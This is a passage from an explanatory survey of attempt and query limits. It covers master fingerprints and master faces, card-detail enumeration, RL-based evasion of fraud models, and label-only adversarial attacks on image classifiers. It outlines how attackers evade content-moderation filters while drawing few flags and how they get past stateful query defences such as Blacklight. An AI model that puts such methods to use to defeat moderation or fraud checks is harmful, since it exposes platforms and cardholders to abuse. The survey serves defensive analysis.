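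The 2017 and 2018 prints were templates, which an attacker can't show to a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, produced complete images. They trained a neural network to generate realistic fingerprints, then searched its possible outputs for one that a commercial matcher wrongly matched to as many people as possible. They ran the search on 360 people and tested the result on another 360, so the 1.11% in the table represents only four people.

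Bontrager and colleagues also tried their images on two matchers that they hadn't used in the search. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the image made from phone-type scans matched 2.78% of people on one and 3.61% on the other. They describe their results on the first matcher as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint. That comparison leaves out the 12 impressions stored for each person, which would give an ordinary print up to a 1.2% chance of a match, so a factor of two or three is a fairer estimate. The images lost most of their advantage on matchers that hadn't been used in the search.

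Enrolling more fingers has the same effect as storing more impressions. With five fingers and 12 impressions of each, one touch of the sensor triggers 60 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, an impostor has about a 0.6% chance of success in one attempt and about 6% in ten. It therefore matters whether a manufacturer measures the false match rate per comparison or per attempt. NIST's requirement applies to the "biometric system", which suggests that it covers the whole attempt. On that reading, a phone with 60 stored impressions needs a false match rate of about 1 in 600,000 per comparison. Storing fewer impressions would help, but *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) notes that a system may need more than ten per finger to recognise its owner reliably. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019), in *MasterPrint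 Attack Resistance*, propose choosing the stored impressions to resist this attack.

### Master faces and the failed replication

Researchers soon tried the same idea on faces. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) reported that an ordinary computer could produce a "master face" in less than a day from freely available parts. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf published the best-known results in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021). They used three face matchers and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photos of 5,749 people. After finding one master face, they removed everyone it matched and searched for another that would match the people who remained. Nine faces matched 44% of the people on two of the matchers and 64% on the third. The false match rate on the first two was about 0.1%,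 so nine random faces would have matched about 0.9% of the people.

Shmelkin and colleagues measured those totals on the same people they had used in the search. In a fairer test on 1,711 people they had held back, a single face still matched 17% to 22% of them. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) later reported even higher coverage from nine images that all looked to a human like one person of the attacker's choice.

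Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues tested the published master faces from two research groups on six newer matchers in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022). At a false match rate of 0.1%, each face matched on average only 0.01% to 0.31% of people, about what an impostor would achieve by presenting their own face. The master faces did no better on the LFW dataset, even though both groups had used much of it in their searches. The researchers concluded that the original faces exploited weaknesses in particular matchers.

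They also argued that the problem would shrink as matchers improved. Suppose a matcher places any two people it can distinguish at least a cutoff distance apart. As templates get longer, the number of people that fit in the space grows exponentially, while the number that one master face can match grows much more slowly. With templates of 128 numbers or more, a single face would match a negligible share of the population, an estimate they extrapolated from calculations for templates of 3 to 10 numbers.

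The replication is convincing evidence that old master faces don't work on new matchers. It is weaker evidence on whether new matchers have weak spots of their own, because Terhörst and colleagues didn't search for master faces tailored to them. Their mathematical argument also assumes perfect separation between people, which is the point in dispute. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) had suggested in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from dense regions, where a matcher gives many people similar templates. If current matchers still have such regions, an attacker who can find them should still have an advantage.

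### Results against current matchers

Many companies rent a face matcher from a provider such as Amazon instead of building their own, and often say so publicly. An attacker can then become a customer of the same provider and compare as many of their own photos as they like without making any attempts on the target. Paik and Hwang used the scores from such comparisons to work out where the matcher places many people's faces close together, and produced faces that fall in those regions. The comparisons on Amazon's service cost about $100. Paik and Hwang then measured how many people in two datasets those faces would match, but didn't attack any real company's system.

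The table gives the results for ten attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The second dataset, CASIA-WebFace, has photos of 10,572 people.

| Matcher | Ten random faces, LFW | Ten master faces, LFW | Ten random faces, CASIA | Ten master faces, CASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.098% | 0.199% | 0.111% | 0.328% |
| ElasticFace | 0.109% | 0.550% | 0.111% | 0.788% |
| ArcFace | 0.095% | 0.646% | 0.096% | 0.794% |
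| AdaFace | 0.091% | 0.324% | 0.116% | 0.686% |

In these tests, master faces were two to eight times as successful as random ones, a much weaker result than the 44% and 64% reported in 2021. On CASIA, ten master faces did about as well against Amazon's matcher as thirty random faces, so the efficiency factor m is about 3. The paper's headline factor of 9.5 is based on very few matches, because it comes from a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, where the master faces matched only 0.076% of people.

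The true advantage could be somewhat higher or lower. Paik and Hwang report their best-performing settings, which an attacker couldn't identify without testing them on the target, but they also skipped a refinement step on Amazon's service to save money. It is also unclear how much the paid access helped. When they made master faces on a different matcher and tried them on Amazon's, ten faces matched 0.091% of people in LFW, no better than chance, but 0.265% in CASIA. Against ArcFace, faces made on a different matcher did better than those tailored to ArcFace.

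Finding the best possible set of ten faces is computationally infeasible, so face recognition has no exact equivalent of the ideal-attacker bound for passwords. But an attacker can choose ten faces one at a time, each time picking the candidate that matches the most people not yet matched. Within the attacker's own sample of people, this is guaranteed to match at least 63% as many as the best set of ten from the same candidates would. Paik and Hwang used a version of this method. When they also gave the attacker full knowledge of a matcher, ten faces matched 0.73% of people in LFW and 1.25% in CASIA. These figures roughly indicate how much a better-informed attacker might gain.

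Lowering the attempt limit does little to offset the advantage of master faces, since five of them still matched more people than ten random faces on all four matchers. A stricter cutoff works better. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, ten master faces matched between 0.02% and 0.11% of people, roughly the 0.1% that NIST's rules allow for a zero-effort impostor. But Amazon's matcher would then reject the right person 6.3% of the time instead of 4.4% when the photos show them at different ages. Providers could also add random noise to the scores they return to customers, which Paik and Hwang expect would make the dense regions harder to find.

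The risk is greater when a camera checks a face against everyone on a list, as at an office door. If a set of faces has a chance ρ of matching any one person, its chance of matching at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ.

For a door that admits 100 employees, the CASIA figures for Amazon's matcher imply that an attacker has about an 11% chance of getting in with ten random faces and a 28% chance with ten master faces. Even the risk from random faces is too high for most purposes, so a match threshold that suits a phone is far too loose for such a door.

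### Detecting fakes and injected images

All these percentages are for digital images sent straight to the matcher. To use such an image at a real camera, an attacker has to display it on a screen, print it or turn it into a mask. Fake-sample detection, which NIST calls presentation attack detection, checks for signs that the sensor is capturing something other than a living person. NIST requires it for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints.

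Fake-sample detection makes master faces much less effective, because they must get past both the detector and the matcher. A good copy of the owner's face will nearly always match, so an overall acceptance rate of 7% means that the detector misses about 7% of fakes. If it misses the same share of master faces, ten of them would succeed against Amazon's matcher only 0.01% to 0.02% of the time. An attacker would do better by recruiting ten strangers to show their real faces. For fingerprints, the same calculation reduces the 2018 experiment's success rate from 17.5% to a little over 1%. A phone without fake-sample detection gets no such reduction. NIST's limit for such phones is five attempts instead of ten, which still permits all five tries used in that experiment.

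The 7% may not apply to master faces. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* recommends fake-sample detection but warns that detectors may generalise poorly, especially when the master faces come from databases unlike those the detector covers. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could animate a master face with deepfake software to pass a check for movement, though they didn't test this. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues simulated the step from digital image to camera and found that master faces could generally still match many people.

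An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds an image directly into the software, for instance from a compromised phone or a program that imitates a camera. A detector that looks for the edges of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss this, so NIST recommends that the service also check whether the sensor and the device are genuine. If that check misses the attack, the attacker can submit master faces in the same digital form that Paik and Hwang tested.

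## Fraud-score cutoffs and limits on card attempts

Online card payments use both kinds of limit described so far. A fraud model scores each payment, and the bank or shop refuses those above a cutoff, much as a phone rejects a face whose match score is too low. Separate rules limit how many times someone can try the same card, as a login page limits wrong passwords.

### From a fraud score to a decision

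To build a fraud model, a company labels a large set of past payments as fraudulent or genuine and trains a program to predict the label. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual inputs. Some come from the payment itself, such as the amount and the merchant's country. Others summarise the recent history of the card and of the merchant's payment terminal. A typical system combines the trained model with rules written by people.

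Suppose the model estimates that a payment has probability p of being fraudulent. Approving a fraud costs L, and turning away an honest customer costs C, which covers the lost profit and the chance that the customer won't come back. Approving the payment therefore has an expected cost of p × L, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is cheaper to refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C).

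When the probability of fraud, p, is small, this is close to refusing a payment whenever p times the loss exceeds the cost of turning away an honest customer.

For a $200 purchase, let L be $200 and C be $10. The cutoff is 10/210, or about 4.8%. But many shops have a third option, which is to challenge the customer, for example by asking for a password or a code from the bank. Suppose 20% of honest customers give up at that point and 10% of fraudsters get through. The expected costs are then:

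| Probability of fraud | Approve | Challenge | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.00 | $2.09 | $9.95 | Approve |
| 5% | $10.00 | $2.90 | $9.50 | Challenge |
| 40% | $80.00 | $9.20 | $6.00 | Refuse |

With these numbers, the shop should approve payments below about 1.1%, refuse those above about 29%, and challenge everything in between.

### How past fraud shapes the limits

These cutoffs are only as accurate as the estimate of p, which depends on how earlier fraudsters behaved. The model is trained to recognize fraud from cases that someone noticed. A bank often learns of a fraud only when the cardholder finds it on a statement, so the newest methods are missing from the training data. If the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the customer was honest.

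Past behaviour also determines what a score means. A model is well calibrated if 0.5% of the payments it scores at 0.5% turn out to be fraudulent. Out of 10,000 such payments, 50 are frauds, and the shop in the example is right to approve them all. If attackers learn to make payments that get the same score and add 500 of them, the share of fraud rises to 550 in 10,500, or 5.2%. With the same costs as before, the shop should now challenge every one of these payments, but it approves them because their score is still 0.5% and the cutoff hasn't changed.

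Companies also limit how many attempts they accept from one card, device, internet address or merchant account within a given period. These are often called velocity limits. Like password lockouts, they can miss attempts that an attacker spreads out.

### Guessing card details across hundreds of shops

*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) showed how large that gap could be. The team, mostly at Newcastle University, examined the payment pages of 389 of the world's most visited websites. All of them required a card number, but they differed in what else they checked. Twenty-six checked only the expiry date, 291 also checked the three-digit security code on the back, and 25 checked the address as well.

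These differences let an attacker who has a card number work out the other details one at a time. Banks typically issue cards for up to five years, so there are at most 60 possible expiry dates, and the attacker can find the right one by trying them on a site that checks only the date. The attacker then uses that date on sites that also check the security code, which has at most 1,000 values. Finding both takes no more than 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 attempts. If every site checked the date and code together, it could take 60 × 1,000 = 60,000.

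Nearly all the sites limited attempts, and 276 allowed between six and ten. But at ten attempts per site, 100 sites are enough to try every three-digit security code. Ali and colleagues wrote a program that did this with their own cards, and it found the expiry date and security code of all seven Visa cards they tried. They made more than 11,000 attempts at security codes without reaching any central limit. Mastercard's network detected the attack after fewer than ten attempts, even when the program spread them over several sites. Fewer than ten guesses at a security code have less than a 1% chance of success.

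This was an attack by volume, with no learning. It worked against Visa cards because each shop saw only its own few failures.

Individual shops could do little about this. Ali and colleagues warned 36 of them, and 28 had changed nothing four weeks later. Two of the eight that responded began checking the customer's address, which gave attackers another detail to confirm by guessing.

The 47 sites that used 3D Secure, a system in which the card's bank can challenge the customer, were safe from the attack because the bank sees every request for the card, wherever it comes from. So few sites used it partly because some customers abandon their purchases when the challenge appears. Ali and colleagues cite an abandonment rate of up to 43% in the United States. In the $200 example, an abandonment rate of 43% instead of 20% would roughly double the fraud probability at which a challenge becomes worthwhile,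 from 1.1% to 2.3%.

### What the card networks count

Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) uses the term "enumeration" for automated guessing of card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. Since June 2025, Visa (2025) has required a merchant's bank to act before the merchant's enumerated transactions reach 300,000 in a month and 20% of its authorization requests for that month, including both approved and declined requests.

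The networks also limit retries of declined payments. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) prohibit retries after certain responses, such as "stolen card" or "invalid card number". For other declines, PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists how many retries each network allows before charging a fee.

| Network | What it counts | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
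| Visa | Enumerated transactions at one merchant in a month | 300,000 and 20% of requests | The merchant's bank must reduce the risk |
| Visa | Retries of a declined payment in 30 days | 20 | A fee of $0.10 or $0.25 per further retry |
| Mastercard | Retries with the same card, merchant and amount in 24 hours | 10 | A fee, $0.50 in the US, per further retry |
| Mastercard | The same, in 30 days | 35 | The same fee |
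| Mastercard | Retries after responses such as "stolen card" | 0 | A breach of the rules |

Mastercard's daily figure used to be 20. According to the payment processor Paya, Mastercard halved it in October 2022.

The retry rules are mainly aimed at merchants, such as those that keep charging a customer whose account is empty. The merchant's side pays the fees, not the card thief. A thief who changes the amount or moves to another shop also starts a new count. Even Mastercard's outright ban covers only repeats of the same transaction with the same card number and expiry date, and a program guessing expiry dates never submits the same pair twice.

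Visa's monthly threshold applies to guessing but is far too high to protect any particular card. An attacker with a large list of card numbers and expiry dates could try one security code on each of 299,999 cards. At odds of 1 in 1,000, about 300 guesses would be right. The threshold is meant to identify merchants with weak controls, so other defences have to stop the attack itself.

For a cardholder, the most important limit is on attempts against one card across all shops, which the card's bank or the network has to enforce. In *Preventing Brute Force Authorization Attacks* (2017), Visa advised banks to consider tightening their settings when a card reaches "a suspicious number of tries in 24 hours", but left the number to each bank. Visa also offers real-time scoring of each payment for signs of enumeration.

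Central monitoring seems to be working. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), the network blocked 13% more enumeration attacks over six months, and losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier. Visa is reporting on its own defences, but the figures suggest the 2017 results are a poor guide to how its network behaves now.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

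An attacker who already has working card details still has to get past the fraud model. Lunghi and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to do this using only the answers it gets from real attempts. Earlier attacks on fraud models depended on the thief being able to read the victim's past payments through malware, which is much harder than stealing a card number.

Their program, FRAUD-RLA, uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. It divides the details of a payment into those the attacker chooses, those the attacker can see but not change, and those hidden from the attacker, such as the card's spending history. Each attempt has four steps:

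1. The program receives a new card and the visible details.
2. A small neural network turns these into a probability distribution over the details the attacker can choose, including how they vary together. The program draws one combination at random.
3. The fraud system approves or refuses the payment. Approval earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0.
4. The program adjusts its network so that combinations like the successful ones become more likely.

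The attacking program can learn only by submitting live transactions, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually send many test queries before the real attempt. The program therefore has to balance trying new combinations against repeating ones that work.

Lunghi and colleagues attacked two kinds of fraud model, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They added a rule that refused payments with extreme values. The data included payments from a simulator of customers and payment terminals, about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013, and purely artificial data. For comparison, they tested "mimicry" attackers, who get a sample of genuine payments in advance and imitate them without learning from refusals.

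They reported average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. Those averages include the early failures, so the table converts them into a success rate for each stage. In the simulated rows, the attacker cannot see or control the card's or terminal's history. In the real-data rows, the attacker controls a quarter of the details, sees another quarter and knows nothing about the rest.

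| Data and fraud model | Attempts 1–300 | Attempts 301–1,000 | Attempts 1,001–4,000 | Best mimicry attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 80% | 99% | 98% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 62% | 66% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 97% | 97% | 26% |

FRAUD-RLA's success depended heavily on the fraud model. The neural network and the random forest each caught 81% to 82% of ordinary fraud in the simulated data. Against FRAUD-RLA, the neural network stopped almost nothing after the first 300 attempts, while the random forest still refused about 70% of payments after 1,000. A company that compared the two models only on past fraud would have had no reason to choose the random forest.

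The attacker learned fastest when it could control every detail of a simulated payment. Against the random forest, its success rate rose from 15% in the first 300 attempts to 46% in the next 700 and 88% after that. The mimicry attacker succeeded 86% of the time from the start, so with that much control, having a sample of genuine payments helped about as much as making a thousand live attempts.

On the real data, the random forest missed about 9% of ordinary frauds. This figure ignores the extra rule, which may have stopped some of those frauds too. If each attempt is independent, a limit of three attempts per card gives an ordinary fraudster about a 25% chance of at least one success. Once trained, FRAUD-RLA succeeds 66% of the time on the first attempt, so even a limit of one would leave the risk far higher than the ordinary fraudster poses with three. An ordinary fraudster would need between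 11 and 12 attempts to reach 66%, which makes the efficiency factor m about 11. For the mimicry attacker, who learns nothing from refusals, m is already about 4.

A limit per card also does little to slow the learning, because the program uses what it learned from one card on the next. To interrupt the learning, the defender would have to recognise that hundreds of payments on different cards come from the same attacker.

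### Other studies of attacks on fraud models

Some attackers could learn to evade a fraud model without testing payments on the real system. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) starts with full access to a simple fraud model, a logistic regression, and calculates small changes that make the model classify a detected fraud as genuine. It then tests whether a random forest trained on the same dataset also misclassifies the altered payments. If it does, an attacker could practise on a model they built themselves. But they would need labelled fraud records to train it, which Lunghi and colleagues consider very hard for an attacker to obtain.

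*Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports attack success rates above 95% against every model it tested, including random forests and other tree-based models, even though the attacker couldn't see inside them. But the data came from credit card applications, where a person fills in one form, so the percentage doesn't carry over to payments. Lunghi and colleagues argue that attacks of this general type are poorly suited to card fraud, because they refine each example through repeated queries and a thief may lose the card after one query.

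Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful check on these percentages in *FraudBench*. They note that many attacks in the literature produce impossible records, such as a payment with a negative amount or a loan whose instalments don't match its size. A bank's software would reject these before they reached the fraud model. Using data from Lending Club, a loan company, they gave the attacker full access to a neural network and compared two ways of handling impossible records. An ordinary attack left an average of 3.7 successful records after they threw out the impossible ones. The attack produced 2,832.3 when they built the constraints into it and let it change only what a borrower controls.

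So a test that discards invalid records can make a weak model look almost unbreakable. On a dataset of online card payments, however, realistic constraints helped the defender. Keeping the records valid increased the number of successful attacks, but limiting the attacker to details within a fraudster's control suppressed them.

That seems to conflict with FRAUD-RLA, which beat neural networks while controlling only a quarter of the details. The likely explanation is that FRAUD-RLA had a wider choice of values. Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of at most 0.1 on a standardised scale, which for an amount is a tenth of a standard deviation, while FRAUD-RLA could choose any value that the rule against extremes allowed. FRAUD-RLA's freedom is more realistic here, because people review only the few payments that the system flags, so a card thief has no reason to stay close to an original payment.

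Zeng and colleagues also compared defences. Training the model on examples of attacks worked best, while clipping unusual values before scoring was unreliable.

### How far the results apply to real payments

The FRAUD-RLA tests on real payments gave the attacker an unrealistic kind of control. To protect customers, the publishers of the data had converted nearly all the payment details into abstract numbers, each a mixture of several details. Lunghi and colleagues picked at random which of these numbers the attacker could control. A real thief chooses an amount and a shop, and can't set such a mixture directly. The simulated data keep the meaning of each detail, and there the random forest resisted attacks well when the attacker had no access to the card's or terminal's history. This result is a good reason to doubt that the 66% would carry over to a bank with a tree-based model. Zeng and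 colleagues describe gradient-boosted trees, another tree-based model, as a common choice in practice, but FRAUD-RLA's tests didn't include them.

Other simplifications favoured the defender. Lunghi and colleagues balanced the data between genuine and fraudulent payments, but only 0.17% of payments in the original 2013 dataset were fraudulent. Their neural network wrongly flagged almost 3% of genuine payments. At the original fraud rate, it would refuse about 18 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. Few banks could tolerate that, and a looser cutoff would let more fraud through. Lunghi and colleagues also used the same FRAUD-RLA settings against every target, so an attacker who tuned them to each one might do better.

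A more serious obstacle is that, in the tests, a refusal can block the card as well as the payment. FRAUD-RLA succeeded in an average of 57% of its first 1,000 attempts against the random forest on real data, which would mean about 430 blocked cards. In the simulated test where it learned little, 4,000 attempts would have blocked about 2,900. Ali and colleagues note that criminals sell card details in bulk, so a gang could perhaps get enough cards, but someone with a single stolen wallet would not have enough.

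The fraud model in the tests also stayed fixed while the attacker learned, whereas banks retrain theirs. Lunghi and colleagues expect retraining to make some attack patterns stop working, but they suspect it may come too late to stop a fast attack. The attacker sees within seconds whether the shop has approved a payment, while the bank may wait weeks for a cardholder to report the fraud. But real refusals are harder to learn from than the ones in the tests. A payment may also be refused because the account is empty or the bank's computer is down, and the attacker can't always tell these causes apart from a high fraud score.

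Banks rarely publish the details of their fraud models, so outsiders have little to check these experiments against. Visa reports that criminals use AI to automate their work, and American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) quotes its warning that fraudsters can "test, adapt and refine tactics in near real time". Visa doesn't give a success rate per attempt for AI-assisted fraud or distinguish it from other fraud in its enumeration totals. Those totals could rise because criminals make more attempts or because each attempt is more likely to succeed, and only the second would show that the old cutoffs rest on a wrong estimate of p.

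## Query limits on image and content classifiers

Many websites run uploaded images through a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories such as "allowed" and "nudity". Someone who wants to post a banned image can alter it slightly, submit it, look at the result and try again. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example* if a person would still recognise it but the classifier gets it wrong. Each submission is called a query and counts as one attempt. The provider hopes to notice or block the attacker before an altered image gets through.

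Some attacks need the classifier's scores, which show how close an image came to a different result, while others need only the label. Attacks also differ in how much they may change the image, which researchers measure as either the largest change to any pixel value or the overall size of all the changes. Query counts are comparable only when the task, the feedback and the permitted change are the same.

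### From thousands of queries to dozens

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from random noise that the classifier labels wrongly and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. They tested it on ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photos into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to find the smallest change it could, but far fewer to find one that people would hardly notice.

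Even an attack that needs 1.2 million queries may be practical. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the attack would take about 11 hours.

The table compares later attacks on one task, making ResNet-50 mislabel half of a set of ImageNet photos without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range. Any wrong label counts. The table gives ranges for the first two attacks because Chen and colleagues measured them at only a few query counts. The figures for RayS, ADBA and DPAttack come from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who developed DPAttack. The last row comes from *Square Attack* by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019).

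| Attack | Year | Feedback | Queries to fool the classifier on half the photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2017 | Label | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 2019 | Label | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| RayS | 2020 | Label | 263 |
| ADBA | 2024 | Label | 102 |
| DPAttack | 2026 | Label | 39 |
| Square Attack | 2019 | Scores | 11 |

The number of queries needed for a label-only attack fell by a factor of between 130 and 510 in nine years. This range excludes the 2017 figure of 1.2 million queries because that attack was looking for the smallest possible change to the input. Comparing that figure with 39 would give a factor of about 30,000.

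The first step down the table may be exaggerated, because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack to minimise the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any pixel. In a later comparison that measured overall size, it needed only 2.6 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. When Liu and colleagues reran HopSkipJump, it fooled ResNet-50 on only 21% of photos within 5,000 queries. In Chen and colleagues' test, it succeeded on half the photos within the same number of queries, with about a third of the permitted change. The table leaves out the rerun because it was probably poor.

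The gains are also smaller on difficult photos. DPAttack needs about one-seventh as many queries as RayS to fool the classifier on half the photos. But RayS fooled it on 89.5% of photos within 1,000 queries and DPAttack fooled it on 89% within 400, so the efficiency factor m is only about 2.5 at that level.

Hiding the scores used to be a strong defence. In 2019, an attacker who saw only labels needed at least 90 times as many queries as one who saw scores. The 2026 label-only attack needs about 3.5 times as many queries as the 2019 score-based attack.

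Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Tencent's. They report that DPAttack needed only 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photos, and these services have no reason to flag a query about a photo of a dog.

### Where the savings came from

Some of the savings came from learning more from each query. The Boundary Attack throws away every step that brings back the correct label. HopSkipJump uses those results too. From an image right at the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one, it tries a batch of B small random changes u₁, u₂, …, u_B and calculates

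direction ≈ (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong after that change and −1 if it is correct. The average points roughly in the direction that takes the image furthest into wrong-label territory, so the failures are as useful as the successes.

RayS saves queries by moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find the right pattern of ups and downs. It first flips the direction of the change for large blocks of pixels, then for smaller ones. To compare two patterns, RayS measures how large a change each one needs to produce a wrong label, which takes several queries. *ADBA* (2024) showed that this precision is often unnecessary. If the attacker tries both patterns at the same strength and only one produces a wrong label, that one is better.

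Attackers also reduced the number of queries by using what they knew before the first one. DPAttack chooses its starting pattern without any queries, based on the kinds of image detail that neural networks tend to be sensitive to. It then treats neighbouring pixels that change in the same direction as one unit, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

An attacker can also practise on a substitute model, a similar classifier that they run themselves. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) measured how much this helps against another ImageNet classifier, Inception-v4. The table shows the average overall size of the change after a given number of queries, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

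| Attack | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | One chosen wrong label, 2,000 queries | One chosen wrong label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| 2025 method, no substitute | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| 2025 method, one substitute | 14.0 | 3.8 | 49.4 | 13.7 |
| 2025 method, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

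With two substitute models, 2,000 queries achieved nearly as much as 10,000 did without any, so m was close to 5. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the advantage had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries. Substitutes therefore help most when queries are scarce, as they are under a query limit. However, Liu and colleagues note that such attacks are much less effective when the substitute and the target have different designs.

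### Flagged queries cost more

A website that filters images doesn't treat all queries alike. It may let a user post a thousand holiday photos but suspend the account after a few banned ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries, the ones that the classifier labels as bad, separately. They write the attacker's cost as

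cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

In every attack measured, the classifier flagged about half of the queries or more. Some queries test random changes near the boundary, and an attacker can't easily avoid flags on those. Others measure the distance to the boundary, usually by binary search, and an attacker can do that with far fewer flags. These distance measurements make up most of RayS's queries but less than a tenth of HopSkipJump's.

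An attacker might have a series of 1,000 images that changes gradually from a harmless picture to a banned one, and want to find where the classifier starts flagging them. A binary search, which tests the middle image and then repeatedly the middle of the remaining half, finds this boundary in about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Testing one image at a time from the harmless end can take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move in steps of about 32 images until the first flag, then go back one step and test the images in between in order. This takes at most about 64 queries and two flags.

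Debenedetti and colleagues applied these searches to OPT, a 2018 attack that spends nearly all its queries measuring distances to the boundary. The table shows how many queries the attack needed to fool ResNet-50 with a change of a fixed overall size. They treated the photo's correct label as the flagged category. The approximate figures are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
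|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, binary search | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, two-stage search | about 23,000 | about 1,200 |
| OPT, one step at a time | about 1.7 million | 686 |

HopSkipJump needs by far the fewest total queries of any attack in the table. But the slowest version of OPT makes 28% fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump, so it is cheaper if a flag costs more than about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

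In 2023, Meta restricted accounts for a day after seven violations, and Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in one album. From such policies, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that one flagged query is as much of a burden to an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. OPT's extra 1.7 million queries therefore may or may not be worth making.

The benefit of a more cautious search is clearer for the RayS attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photos that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The cautious version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If each account allows seven flagged queries, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The cautious version costs less overall once a flagged query costs the attacker about twice as much as an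 unflagged one.

This detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models. The attacker had to change pixel values by up to about 13% of their range, enough for people to notice, compared with about 3% for ResNet-50. One likely reason is that real services accept only images with 256 brightness levels per colour, and many published attacks rely on much finer adjustments.

The query counts for DPAttack include queries that weren't flagged, so they don't show how many accounts an attacker would lose. About three quarters of RayS's queries on ResNet-50 were flagged. If the same share of DPAttack's queries were flagged, attacking a typical photo would draw about 29 flags, which would take five accounts at seven flags each. RayS drew 244 flags, enough to use up 35 accounts, but it worked under a stricter limit on how much the image could change.

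### Defences that remember past queries

The cautious searches avoid flags by sending long runs of nearly identical images. A provider can look for those runs even when the classifier flags none of the images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known defence of this kind. It cuts each queried image into overlapping segments, converts each segment into a short code and keeps a small set of the codes as a fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many codes, so Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint matches an earlier one closely enough.

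An earlier defence compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts. Blacklight compares queries from all users. In Li and colleagues' tests, it detected most attacks within two to six queries. When the attackers carried on from new accounts, their success rate was 0%.

Needing fewer queries wouldn't alone have helped those attackers much, since two similar queries can be enough to trigger Blacklight. Li and colleagues simulated attacks that received perfect information from every query, and Blacklight still detected 81% of one type and 100% of another.

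Blacklight has to clear its memory periodically, for example once a day. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), Blacklight's developers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack. That estimate depends on how many queries the attack takes. At one query a day, an attack that needs 39 queries would take less than six weeks.

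Feng and colleagues found a much faster way past the defence. From each rejection, the attacker can infer that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method uses some early queries to measure how different two images must be to avoid rejection, then keeps later queries just far enough apart while still making progress. They added it to six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight and three other defences that compare queries. The success rate of the best attacks rose from near 0% to almost 100%. They also tried several changes to the defences, but the attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

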